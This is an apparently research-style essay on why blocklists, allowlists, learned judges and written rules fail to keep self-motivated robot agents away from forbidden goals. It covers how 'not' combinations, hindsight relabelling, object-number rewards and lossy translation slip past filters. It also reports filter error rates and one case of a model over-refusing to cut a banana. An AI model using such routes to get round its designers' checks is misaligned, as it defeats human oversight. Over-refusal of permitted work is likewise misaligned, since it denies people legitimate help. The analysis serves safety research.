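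The groups make the list much shorter than it would be if the agent could combine words freely. Playground's 50 words can form about 6.4 million strings of up to four words, including ones that make no sense. Reading them all would take two years without a break.

### What an allowlist would cost

Imagined goals help agents learn, so a designer may worry that restricting them would make the agent less capable. Colas and colleagues compared several ways of imagining goals, though they didn't test a safety filter.

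| Condition | Sentences the agent could imagine | Success on held-back goals |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic | all its usual output | better than without imagination |
| Oracle | only the achievable test goals | level with the heuristic |
| Low precision | the heuristic's output plus random strings of words | no significant gain over no imagination |
| Random goals | only random strings of words | no significant gain over no imagination |

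The oracle condition works like an allowlist. It lets through the test goals that the heuristic finds, rejects the rest, and adds the eight sentences about flowers. The agents did equally well with this perfect filter and with the unfiltered heuristic, so in this setting an allowlist need not make an agent worse at handling unfamiliar goals.

The low-precision result suggests that filtering could even help an agent that produces a lot of nonsense. When Colas and colleagues added a random string for each imagined sentence that was not a test goal, the benefit of imagination largely disappeared. Agents in the low-precision and random conditions also interacted less with the things the partner described, because they spent time on meaningless goals.

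An allowlist would reduce one kind of exploration, though. Agents with the oracle didn't bring more supplies to furniture, because the oracle never let through goals such as "grow any lamp". Nothing is lost in Playground, where furniture can't grow. But Colas and colleagues could build the oracle only because they had written the world's rules and knew what could grow. Designers who don't know what can grow in their own world would have to guess, and if they left "grow any plant" off the allowlist, their agent might never practise it.

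The oracle rejected only goals that were impossible or meaningless. A safety filter would also reject some achievable goals, which could deprive the agent of useful practice. These experiments don't measure that effect.

### Combining goals with "not"

Agents can also make new goals by combining known ones with "and", "or" and "not", as Colas and colleagues describe in their survey. These combinations can get round a word filter more easily than goals made by the word-swapping heuristic.

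Suppose a filter bans the word "human" but permits "grasp any animal" and goals about each of the other nine animals. An agent could then set itself the goal of grasping any animal that is not a dog, cat, chameleon, fly, parrot, mouse, lion, pig or cow. The only animal left is a human, but every part of the goal is permitted and the banned word never appears.

Blocking "animal" as well would stop this example, but adding "not" to even one harmless goal can cause trouble. If the agent may aim for anything except grasping a dog, picking up a human counts as success.

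A filter that checks outcomes works better. The DECSTR robot arm, for example, can put its blocks into 35 arrangements, which can form 2³⁵ different sets, or about 34 billion. Using "and", "or" and "not", the agent could in principle express a huge number of these sets as goals. But a designer who wants to forbid towers still needs to rule out only six arrangements, however the agent describes its goal.

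### New words

The list of 358 sentences is complete only while the vocabulary stays the same. Each new word adds to both the designer's grammar and the larger set of sentences the agent could imagine.

| New word | Sentences added to the grammar | Sentences added to what the agent could imagine |
|---|---|---|
| a living thing, such as "child" | 8 | 8 |
| a piece of furniture, such as "heater" | 4 | 8 |
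| a colour, such as "yellow" | 62 | 92 |
| a verb used like "grasp", such as "throw" | 151 | 164 |

For the word "heater", the grammar adds only sentences about grasping a heater. The agent could also imagine four sentences about growing one, which could lead it to take water to a heater.

New words also combine with each other. If one programmer adds "child" and another adds "throw", the grammar gains 163 sentences, four more than the 159 that the words would add separately. Those four are about throwing a child, and neither programmer will see them if each checks only the sentences that their own word adds to the old grammar.

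In the experiments, the partner was a program with a fixed set of descriptions, so it could not introduce words its designers hadn't chosen. But Colas and colleagues hope that people will eventually provide the descriptions, and people don't keep to a fixed vocabulary. Someone might tell the agent that it threw a red cat. The agent would learn the goal "throw red cat", and if "grasp red cat" was one of its templates, it would add "throw" to its group of verbs. That single remark could give the agent up to 164 new sentences.

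A word with two meanings can do more damage. If the partner uses "orange" for both a colour and a fruit, the heuristic groups it with the colours after "grasp orange cat" and with the nouns after "grasp any orange". Because the heuristic doesn't distinguish between meanings, the two groups can gradually merge, which allows sentences like "grasp dog cat". After learning this word, the agent could imagine 460 sentences if the groups stayed separate and 7,086 if they merged completely, which would raise the reading time from about 77 minutes to nearly 20 hours.

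Most of the additional sentences would be nonsense, but the agent would still act on them. Its policy turns any goal, including the random numbers it starts with, into movement. A designer can't easily predict what the agent would do when told to "grasp dog cat".

New sentence patterns can add even more goals. Colas and colleagues propose extending the language with relations between objects, as in "grasp any X left of Y". With Playground's 37 nouns in each position, that one pattern gives 1,369 sentences, not counting those with colour words.

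### When to make the list again

A designer doesn't need a new list every time the agent learns a goal. If the agent hears "grasp blue sofa" for the first time, the sentence is already among the 358, along with everything the agent could make from it by swapping words. The designer needs to recompute the list when:

- the partner uses a new word;
- the partner uses a new sentence pattern;
- two groups of interchangeable words start to merge;
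- a programmer changes how the agent composes its goals.

Even if the list stays the same, it may also need another review when the world changes, for example if someone brings a baby into a room where the agent is allowed to "grasp any small thing".

Imagined goals can lead to such changes. Teodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing a goal it made up may discover new situations and possible actions, and can then turn those discoveries into further goals. Once a human partner has to use a new word to describe one of them, the designer's list is out of date.

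Until the designer makes a new list, the agent could keep collecting descriptions but leave any sentence with an unfamiliar word out of its known goals. The heuristic then can't use the word, so the old list remains complete.

A designer could also stop adding words after an early stage of training. Colas and colleagues tested agents whose partner was present only for the first tenth of their attempts. Those that could imagine goals still did significantly better on the held-back goals than agents without imagination whose partner stayed throughout. The comparison used only five runs of each kind, in a world where agents discover nearly all the described goals early on. Still, it suggests that a designer could fix the vocabulary once the partner leaves, list every goal the agent could still imagine, and let the agent keep learning from that fixed list.

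## Where in the learning process a block must act

Even a complete blocklist has no effect unless the agent's program checks goals against it. IMAGINE's program handles goal sentences at several points in every round of training, so a filter at one point can still let forbidden goals through at the others.

### Five points of entry

Suppose the designer has forbidden "grasp any human". The training procedure that Colas and colleagues published can use this sentence at five points.

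| Point in the round | What a filter there stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The partner describes the final scene | The agent never hears the sentence | The agent may compose the sentence itself |
| The program adds the descriptions to the known goals | The agent can't pick the sentence from its known goals | The agent may compose it, and the judge still learns what it means |
| The agent imagines new sentences | The agent can't compose the sentence | The partner may describe a grasped human, which makes the sentence a known goal |
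| The program picks a target | The agent never sets out to achieve the sentence | The agent may practise it afterwards on old attempts |
| The program relabels old attempts | The agent earns no reward for the sentence in practice | The agent may still pick it as a target and try |

The program picks targets from the known and imagined goals, and it relabels old attempts with goals from the same two sets. A designer can therefore cover the last four points with one check that removes forbidden goals from both sets before the program uses them. The program rebuilds the imagined set after every attempt, so the check has to run just as often. A filter placed only where the agent picks its target would leave forbidden goals available for relabeling.

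If the partner stops saying "grasp any human" after the agent has learned it, the learned reward function will receive a negative example of that goal from every later scene with a human in the hand. That might weaken the reward for the forbidden goal, but it would also make the function unreliable for detecting forbidden outcomes. Colas and colleagues also tried a partner that gave one true and one false description per attempt. With that partner, silence would not count as a negative example.

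Removing the sentence from the known goals, by contrast, keeps the policy from practising it but lets the judge go on learning what "grasp any human" means, because the program stores the partner's descriptions for the judge in a separate step. This helps a designer who wants the judge to recognise a grasped human. But the judge and the policy share a language encoder, the network that turns sentences into numbers, so the policy may still respond sensibly to a sentence it has never practised.

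In agents that break a goal into steps, a forbidden goal can enter at a sixth point, when the agent chooses the steps. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent in which a language model picks the steps and a small network carries them out. The steps come from the same list as the goals, so a goal that the agent may not choose for itself could return as a step towards another one. The program mostly offers the language model steps that the network will probably manage, but it gives every goal a small minimum chance of being offered so that neglected goals still get some practice. A blocklist would have to remove a goal before the program applied that minimum.

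### Rewards for accidents

Hindsight relabelling is the easiest entry point to overlook. It works because an agent's goal has no effect on how the world responds to its actions. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes the general method of taking an attempt recorded under goal g, replacing g with another goal g′, and recomputing the reward at each step as R(s, g′), where s is the state that the step led to. An attempt that failed at g may count as a success at g′.

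IMAGINE's memory stores each movement with the scenes before and after it, but no goal. To train the policy, the program draws stored movements and gives each one a goal. It scans 40 candidate sentences per movement, with a target of half the movements in each batch earning a reward.

Suppose the agent reaches for a red cat but grasps a human instead. The program may later draw that movement from memory and find "grasp any human" among the 40 candidate goals. The judge then returns 1, and the policy learns from the accident as if grasping a human had been the goal.

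Such accidents can happen even when the agent doesn't ask for a human. Each scene contains one to three random objects. If the program draws them evenly from the 32 types, a human appears by chance in about 3 per cent of attempts to grow something and about 9 per cent of attempts to reach a zone.

Relabelling also supplies far more of the agent's practice than choosing targets does. Colas and colleagues run six copies of the agent in parallel, and after every two attempts each copy trains for 50 rounds on batches of 256 stored movements. If each round uses one batch, a copy attaches goals to 12,800 movements for every two targets it picks.

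Two results from the text-based kitchen of Teodorescu and colleagues suggest that a filter on targets alone might achieve little. One agent drew its targets from the 14 relevant goals plus 100 nonsense ones, such as substances with made-up names, so about 88 per cent of its targets were impossible. It still scored 68 on the relevant goals, not significantly different from the basic agent's 72, because the partner relabelled its attempts with whatever the agent had achieved. Another agent always had a relevant target but got no relabelling, and scored only 4.

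The comparison is imperfect because the agent without relabelling also used a different kind of memory, and the one with nonsense targets still aimed at a relevant goal about one time in eight. Nobody removed a relevant goal from the targets altogether. But the gap is so large that a designer should expect an agent to learn a good deal about goals it rarely or never chooses.

Some methods do not use rewards. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes one in which the agent imitates its relabelled attempts, treating each one as a demonstration of how to reach the outcome it produced. The paper proposes also teaching the agent what it failed to achieve. That would not protect the human in the example, because the agent would learn that this movement is a poor way to grasp a red cat but would still learn that it is a good way to grasp a human.

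*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies the technique to vision-language-action models, the kind of robot controller that HazardArena tested. When a robot can't yet do a task, the method relabels its failed attempts as the tasks they did accomplish and trains on those, so that the progress carries over to the original task. A blocklist that checked only the robot's instructions would miss these new labels.

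Even a filter on the labels blocks only particular wordings. If "grasp any animal" is still permitted, the program can reward the same accident under that label. A hand-written outcome test would cancel that reward but would not add a penalty, because IMAGINE's rewards are always 0 or 1. The agent would get the same 0 for grasping a human as for an attempt in which nothing happened.

### Does an agent learn goals it never practises?

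Even if the designer filters at all of these points and the agent never practises the forbidden sentence in any form, the agent may still become able to achieve the goal that sentence describes.

The nearest evidence comes from a version of IMAGINE that Colas and colleagues call the low-coverage condition, which in effect had a well-placed blocklist with random entries. The program randomly discarded half of the new sentences the agent imagined, a different half in each run. The discarded sentences were in neither the known nor the imagined goals, so the agent could not pick them as targets or use them as new labels.

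Colas and colleagues then compared agents' success on two groups of held-back goals about growing plants, those the agent had imagined and those the program had thrown away. They found no significant difference between the groups, and success on both was significantly higher than in agents that imagined nothing. The agents had improved at the discarded goals by practising similar ones.

Withholding half of the sentences did not make the agents less active either. They interacted with the things in the withheld goals more often than agents that kept all their imagined sentences. Colas and colleagues think this is because these agents had fewer goals to practise and so mastered each one better.

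However, the condition is a weak test of blocking, because a random filter almost always leaves close relatives of each discarded sentence in place. The 44 held-back sentences about growing plants combine each of 11 nouns with "red", "blue", "green" and "any". If the program discards each sentence with a probability of one half, it discards all four versions of a given noun only one time in 16. On average, a run therefore loses less than one noun completely, and it would practically never lose all 44 sentences. An agent that may not practise "grow red tree" but can practise "grow any tree" and "grow blue tree" has not lost much. A designer who wanted to suppress a skill would remove all the related sentences together.

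The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the two groups were equal, since ten runs may be too few to detect a modest gap. The comparison covers only plant-growing, and Colas and colleagues ran it to study generalisation, not safety.

### New combinations, a missing family and an unknown word

The goals that the partner never mentioned provide a second source of evidence. Colas and colleagues chose them to test five kinds of generalisation. They first measured zero-shot success, or success before any practice on those goals.

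| Goals the partner never described | Number | Zero-shot success of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of colour and object, such as "grasp blue door" | 4 | excellent |
| Grasping an animal, using the word "animal" | 4 | excellent |
| Grasping a fly | 4 | excellent |
| Growing a plant (not a flower) | 44 | average, with a ceiling of about half |
| Anything containing the word "flower" | 8 | failure |

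The ceiling for plants comes from the agents' initial habit of bringing them food as often as water.

These results help explain the overall figure of 51 per cent for agents without imagination. If "excellent" means nearly 100 per cent, and the plants are at 50 per cent and the flowers at zero, the average over the 64 goals is 53 per cent. On this rough reconstruction, the agents could do nearly all the new combinations, about half of the plant-growing and none of the goals about flowers, rather than being half competent at everything.

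The flies are the most worrying case for someone writing a blocklist, because the agents could grasp them even though every sentence about grasping flies was missing.

Removing a larger family, the goals about growing plants, did limit the agents, but only because plants need different treatment from animals. If food also made plants grow, what the agents had learned to do with animals would presumably have worked on plants every time. The limit also weakened once the agents imagined these goals and practised them.

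Only the unknown word remained an obstacle. Colas and colleagues report that an unfamiliar word seems to disturb the agents' behaviour. Imagination could not help, because the agents never composed a sentence containing "flower".

Withholding individual sentences probably limits an agent's competence less than withholding a word or a whole family of goals. This is an inference, because no experiment has compared the three directly, and the words, families and sentences also differed in other ways.

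Withholding a word also doesn't remove the agent's ability to do what the word describes. The partner did describe grasping plants, and a flower is a plant in Playground, so an agent told to "grasp any plant" can succeed by picking up a flower, whether or not it knows the word "flower". If the designer withheld "human" in the same way, users could not order the agent to grasp a human by name, but the agent would be just as physically able to grasp one.

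Even this obstacle exists only if the agent learned its whole language from the partner. HERAKLES instead uses a pre-trained language model that has already learned most English words. Carta and colleagues trained it in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game about gathering materials and making tools. It succeeded 92 per cent of the time both at "collect wood", a goal from its training, and at "acquire wood", a wording it had never trained on.

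They also tested "make wood sword", which was not among the training goals. The agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for "make wood pickaxe", which it had trained on. The two tasks need the same preparation and differ only in the last action. Both figures varied widely between runs, so the small gap means little, but the agent could clearly make swords without having practised. Blocking swords as a training goal while allowing pickaxes would therefore have done little to stop the agent from making swords.

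### The same ability serves permitted and blocked goals

One possible solution is to build an agent that generalises less. Colas and colleagues compared two designs for the policy network. In the modular design, the same small network processes each object separately, together with the hand and the goal, and the program adds up the results. The agent can then use what it learns about grasping a cat to grasp a fly. The flat design processes the whole scene at once, so the agent has to learn much more about each object from scratch.

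| Policy | Described goals | Held-back goals, with imagination | Held-back goals, without imagination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 95% | 76% | 51% |
| Flat | 40% | 15% | 17% |

Imagining goals raised the modular policy's success on held-back goals by 25 percentage points. It made no significant difference to the flat policy, which could not use the judge's rewards for imagined goals to improve its behaviour.

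A flat policy would be much worse at blocked goals, but it also fails at more than half of the goals the partner does describe. A flat judge was too inaccurate to train a policy. The generalisation that makes the agent useful also lets it achieve blocked goals, and nothing in these experiments shows how to prevent that while keeping the agent useful.

### An experiment that would settle it

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have trained an autotelic agent under a blocklist and then tested it on the blocked goals. The closest recent work holds goals back to test how well agents generalise. Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, go further than IMAGINE in one respect, since language models in their system write the objectives as short programs. The system checks each program's syntax and runs it in a sandbox before training a policy on it. These checks test whether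 the code works, but not whether the objective is desirable.

Playground would be a good place for the missing experiment, because Colas and colleagues released the code for both the world and the agent. The forbidden outcome could be a hand holding a human, which fulfils 15 of the grammar's sentences. Separate groups of agents would train under different conditions:

- no block;
- the 15 sentences blocked only when the agent picks a target;
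- the 15 sentences blocked at all five points;
- the word "human" withheld everywhere;
- all 51 sentences that grasping any animal can fulfil blocked at all five points;
- 15 randomly chosen sentences blocked at all five points, as a control.

The experimenters would record how often each agent set out to grasp a human, how often it ended up holding one during ordinary play, and how well it did on permitted goals. After training, they would give each agent the blocked sentences and see whether it could carry them out. They should also test the agents that never heard "human" with "grasp any animal" in a scene where the only animal is a human, because these agents could fail the blocked sentences only because they don't know the word, even if they are able to grasp a human.

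*Habitats* suggests two further measurements. Bolouri and colleagues score every policy on every objective in the population, including those it did not train on. A similar grid, with one row for each blocking condition and one column for each goal, would show which skills the agent learns despite a block. They also tested how quickly stored skills could be reused for new tasks. In a card game, a program trained for 10,000 rounds to switch between existing policies did better on ten unfamiliar tasks than policies trained from scratch for 20,000. In Playground, the experimenters could lift the block at the end and count how many attempts the agent needed to master the forbidden goal. If it needed only a few, the block had done little more than delay the skill.

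With ten runs per condition, the experiment would need 60 runs. Colas and colleagues report about 36 hours per run on six processor cores, so a single 64-core machine could finish all 60 in about nine days.

It would be unsafe to measure this skill in a real robot by letting it try to grasp people. The estimator that Gaven and colleagues built for their agent might help, because it predicts success on goals the agent has never attempted. For grasping, its predictions were off by an average of one percentage point, but for growing carnivores, the hardest family, they were off by 30 points and tended to be too high. The goals it was tested on came from the same families as the training goals, however, and prediction would be harder if the designer had removed a whole family.

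## Goals proposed by a language model

The blocklists and allowlists of goal sentences described so far all start from a vocabulary that someone can write down. When a language model writes the goals, the designer can list them only after the agent has set them.

Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, describe an early agent of this kind, LMA3. It plays CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen, where each attempt lasts 25 actions. ChatGPT does three jobs:

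- after each attempt, it describes up to ten things the agent achieved;
- after the first 4,000 attempts, it also proposes a goal before each new attempt and splits it into two to four steps that the agent has already mastered;
- it judges whether the agent achieved each goal.

In 10,000 attempts, the agent collected about 9,000 distinct goals, while an agent with goals handwritten by engineers collected 69. Some of the 9,000 use words that don't appear in the game, such as "waste food" and "wield the knife". A person could read all 9,000 in 25 hours, but the list wouldn't cover every goal in the next run, because each agent found some goals that no other agent did.

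Most of the variety in goals came from ChatGPT's descriptions of past attempts. Adding the goal proposals increased it only slightly, while adding 11 more elaborate examples to the description prompt had a large and lasting effect. A blocklist that checked only the proposals would therefore miss most of the goals, much as a filter on IMAGINE's targets misses the goals that the agent practises through relabelling.

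The judge was also unreliable. When Colas and colleagues compared its verdicts with human labels on 100 attempts, it missed 9 per cent of the successes and counted 9 per cent of the failures as successes.

The list of actions in CookingWorld does stay short, with 143 actions that take 24 minutes to read. If the designer removes the action of picking up the knife, the agent can't cut anything, however it words its goals. But removing single actions doesn't help with harm that comes from a combination of actions. On most steps the agent can choose from at least 30 actions, so there are more than 10³⁶ possible sequences of 25 actions.

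### What limits later agents

Some later agents, such as Gaven and colleagues' agent, avoid the problem by choosing from a supplied set of goals. Others have only general instructions, which don't give a reviewer a list of goals to check. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* points out that an agent's implementation and system prompt (its standing instructions) always constrain its goals, even if the prompt is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports an experiment in which models including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 ran in repeated cycles with a memory and a way to message the operator. Their prompt said that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. Project Sid, which *Is this machine playing?* describes, is more restrictive because its agents form their goals within personality traits and community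 objectives that the designers supply.

### Goals written as code

A language model can also write a goal as a short program that scores what the agent does. The 2024 paper *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL* proposes an agent that trains on such programs. The paper's preliminary experiments suggest that the method produces a higher proportion of learnable goals than an adapted version of an earlier system. Gaven and colleagues also think goals in code are promising because language models write code well. The *Habitats* system took the same approach in 2026.

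Writing goals as code removes one source of error, since the program defines success and the agent doesn't have to learn what a sentence means. But it makes word filters less useful. A filter that rejects every program containing "human" will still pass a program that rewards the agent for holding object number 3, even when object number 3 is a human.

The designer might then want a checker that works out what each program rewards, but no checker can do this for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has it.

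For example, no checker can always tell whether a reward program ever gives a point for grasping a human. For any program P, one can write a reward program that runs P and gives a point for grasping a human only if P finishes. A checker that always worked could therefore be used to determine whether P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that approves only programs it can prove harmless, though such a checker would also refuse many harmless ones. The designer can also set a time limit and test each reward program on staged scenes, but passing those tests is weak evidence of how the program will behave in other scenes.

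A more direct method is to use a hand-written test that checks the outcome and cancels the reward if the outcome is forbidden, without examining the reward program. The same kind of test could cancel rewards from IMAGINE's learned judge. This method works with any reward program that finishes running, but the program may still reward the agent for coming very close to a forbidden outcome.

### A language with less freedom

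Rice's theorem applies to languages in which one can write any program. A designer can avoid it by making the agent use a more limited language.

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) designed a language of this kind in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* to study how people invent goals. They asked participants to make up games in a simulation of a child's bedroom, then translated 98 of the games into short programs. For example, a program can specify that the agent holds a ball, then throws it, and the ball ends up in a bin. An interpreter turns the program into a state machine, which goes through a recording of someone playing and calculates a score.

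If a machine has a finite number of states, a checker can follow every route through it and find the ones that earn a reward, much as an automaton can filter a grammar exactly. The language was not designed for safety checks, and its scoring rules include arithmetic, which a checker would have to handle separately. But a condition such as "the agent holds a ball" cannot contain an arbitrary computation. The language can also express things to avoid, which Playground's grammar can't. For example, one participant's game was to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

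The set of possible programs is still infinite, and a sample of them soon goes out of date. Davidson and colleagues found 126 different structures in the games, ignoring which objects were involved. Half appeared only once, and these made up about 12 per cent of all occurrences. By the Good–Turing estimate, roughly one in eight structures in further games of this kind would be new.

### Making the model write within the grammar

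A designer who already has a goal grammar can use constrained decoding to force a language model to follow it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model gives every token a probability, and a program picks one. Constrained decoding adds a check, before the program picks, of which tokens the grammar allows.

1. The program works out which tokens could still lead to a complete sentence of the grammar.
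2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, then picks a token.
4. It repeats these steps until the sentence is complete.

If the designer has already removed the forbidden sentences from the grammar, the model can't write any of them. Lists of forbidden goals then work again, but they have the same limits as before. The agent can't express a goal that the grammar has no words for, and a permitted sentence can still have a harmful meaning.

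Constrained decoding can also change which permitted goals the model proposes. In a made-up example, the model begins with "grasp" 90 per cent of the time and "grow" 10 per cent of the time. After "grasp", it nearly always continues with "any human", which is forbidden, and 1 per cent of the time with "any dog". After "grow", it always continues with "any plant".

| Goal | Without a filter | Constrained decoding | Discard and try again |
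|---|---|---|---|
| grasp any human | 89.1% | 0% | 0% |
| grasp any dog | 0.9% | 90% | 8.3% |
| grow any plant | 10% | 10% | 91.7% |

In constrained decoding, the program picks "grasp" before the filter removes "human", so a goal that the model would hardly ever have proposed becomes its usual choice. Letting the model finish each sentence and then discarding the forbidden ones keeps the permitted goals in their original proportions, but here it would take about nine attempts per permitted goal.

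In *The Auton Agentic AI Framework*, Cao, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the second method for business software. If an agent's output doesn't fit a declared format, the system corrects it or asks the model to try again. The designer also lists the tools that the agent may use. In their example, an agent that reviews code has two tools, one to fetch the proposed changes and one to post a comment. A list this short is easy to check however freely the agent words its goals, but it doesn't control what the comment says.

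### Translating free text into the grammar

Alternatively, the model can propose goals in ordinary language, and a second program can translate each one into the grammar. The designer's filter then checks the translation, and the agent drops any goal that has no translation.

The translation may leave out what makes a goal dangerous. In the small kitchen grammar with 16 goals, the nearest match for "put the pan of hot oil in the sink and run the tap" is the goal of putting the pan on the sink, which is on the safe list. The grammar has no words for the oil or the water. If the agent then acts on the original wording, the filter has approved a different goal from the one the agent pursues. The agent should therefore receive only the translation, although the pan it moves would still contain hot oil.

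Translation can be hard even for people. Davidson and colleagues translated the games by hand and adjusted the target language as they went, yet they still thought the translation "unlikely to be lossless". They left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex. They also say it isn't obvious how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school. Rejecting every goal that doesn't fit the language would therefore remove some of the most interesting goals along with the vague ones.

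### Robots that proposed their own tasks

In the third approach, a language model checks each proposed goal against a list of rules instead of a list of goals. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) tried this on real robots at Google DeepMind. Over seven months, 53 robots attempted tasks about 77,000 times in four office buildings, with more than 6,650 different instructions.

Each robot drove up to some objects, and a vision model described the camera image. A language model then proposed tasks, following a written "robot constitution". Under its rules, the robot had to avoid people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment, and could not attempt tasks that required heavy lifting or two arms. Next, a language model checked each task against the rules and either rejected it or specified how the robot should carry it out. People supervised the robots throughout.

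Ahn and colleagues checked 259 proposed tasks by hand. The filter had rejected only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, but 93 per cent of the tasks it kept were acceptable because most of the proposals were acceptable before filtering.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 200 | 28 | 228 |
| Unsuitable | 14 | 17 | 31 |
| Total | 214 | 45 | 259 |

The filter reduced the share of unsuitable tasks from 12 to 6.5 per cent, but it also rejected 28 acceptable tasks. A filter that rejected nothing would have classified 88 per cent of the tasks correctly. Fourteen unsuitable tasks got through, though they weren't necessarily dangerous, because "unsuitable" also includes tasks that the robot couldn't do. All 14 were meant for a person to perform by remote control, and the operators refused them. An agent that practises alone would have no operator to refuse such tasks.

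In a harder test, the experimenters put people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals in front of the robot. When the prompt contained no rules, only 18 per cent of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. The figure rose to 70 per cent with the rules in the prompt, and to 83 per cent when the filter also used them. Five of the 30 tasks that the filter kept were still unsuitable.

Ahn and colleagues also tested a very simple grammar, in which a program combined a random verb from a fixed list with an object in view. Of the resulting tasks, 52 per cent were feasible, compared with 83 per cent when the language model wrote tasks freely. A language model confined to the same template could presumably avoid many infeasible tasks, such as "open keyboard", so the gap probably overstates how much constrained decoding would reduce feasibility.

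### How much written rules help

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, tested written rules on a much larger scale. Each item in their ASIMOV benchmark describes a situation, sometimes with a picture, followed by a question about whether an instruction is undesirable. Some situations come from hospital injury reports. Others come from ordinary photographs taken by a robot's or a person's camera, which an image model edits to add something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on a table.

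A language model also wrote rules to prevent the harm in the generated scenes. To improve a rule, it repeatedly generated a case where the rule would give the wrong result and amended the rule to cover it. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 sets of rules, all with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that Google has since replaced. They measured how often the model's answers agreed with people's, first normally and then with a prompt to swap good and bad but still obey the rules.

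| Rules | Length in characters | Normal | Good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Two lines about what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The headline result of 84.3 per cent is the average of the two figures in the last row. In the normal test, the longest rules raised agreement by only four percentage points, and two lines of rules did slightly better. Detailed rules helped much more when the model's own judgement was unreliable, because a model can follow a rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" without any sense of good and bad. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model without rules, since it had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was desirable.

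Even with the longest rules, the model's judgments differed from people's about one time in eight. Those rules are also about as long as a short novel, which is a lot for a person to review. In a live demonstration with another set of rules, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that no written rules can cover every case and that a model also needs common sense to interpret them.

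### A list of hazards that can grow

Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, use a list of hazards instead. Their system, SafeGate, screens only commands from users, but the same check could in principle screen goals that a robot sets itself.

A language model looks for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what is known about the person. For each, it considers physical harm, psychological harm, the robot's limits and how the task will leave the room. The system then tries to match each hazard to a template in a human-written library. A template specifies what must stay true during the task, what the robot must check before certain actions and when it must stop.

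Finally, a fixed set of rules makes the decision, without a language model. SafeGate rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. If important information is missing, it asks the user a question. If a hazard matches no template, it holds the command and asks the user to write a new template. Otherwise, it lets the robot proceed under the conditions in the templates.

Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with four other systems on 230 made-up commands, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 safe and 47 ambiguous.

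| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o with a safety prompt | 0% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a safety prompt | 0% | 12.0% |
| SELP | 26% | 85.5% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 74.7% |

SELP is a robot planner that uses constrained decoding. It treats every command as safe and constrains only the plan, so its 26 per cent is the result with no check on the goal itself. RoboGuard did far worse here than in its own developers' tests, where it let through under 3 per cent of attacks. Its developers and the SafeGate team chose different commands and rules, so neither figure is a good guide to how RoboGuard would do elsewhere.

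The same caution applies to SafeGate's zero out of 100, because its developers wrote the first templates and put together the benchmark. Even if the commands were a fair sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent. SafeGate also blocked every task in 30 simulated scenarios, but all of them were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have done equally well. SafeGate asked for help with only 28 per cent of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-4o.

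An agent that invents its own goals could ask for help very often. SafeGate held 9.2 per cent of the benchmark commands for a person to handle. At that rate, LMA3's 9,000 goals would produce about 830 requests, though fewer would need a new template as the library grew.

The library makes SafeGate stricter than an ordinary blocklist, because an unlisted hazard stops the robot. But this protection depends on the language model identifying the hazard. If the model does not flag putting a pan of hot oil under a running tap as a hazard, there is nothing to match to a template, and the robot may go ahead.
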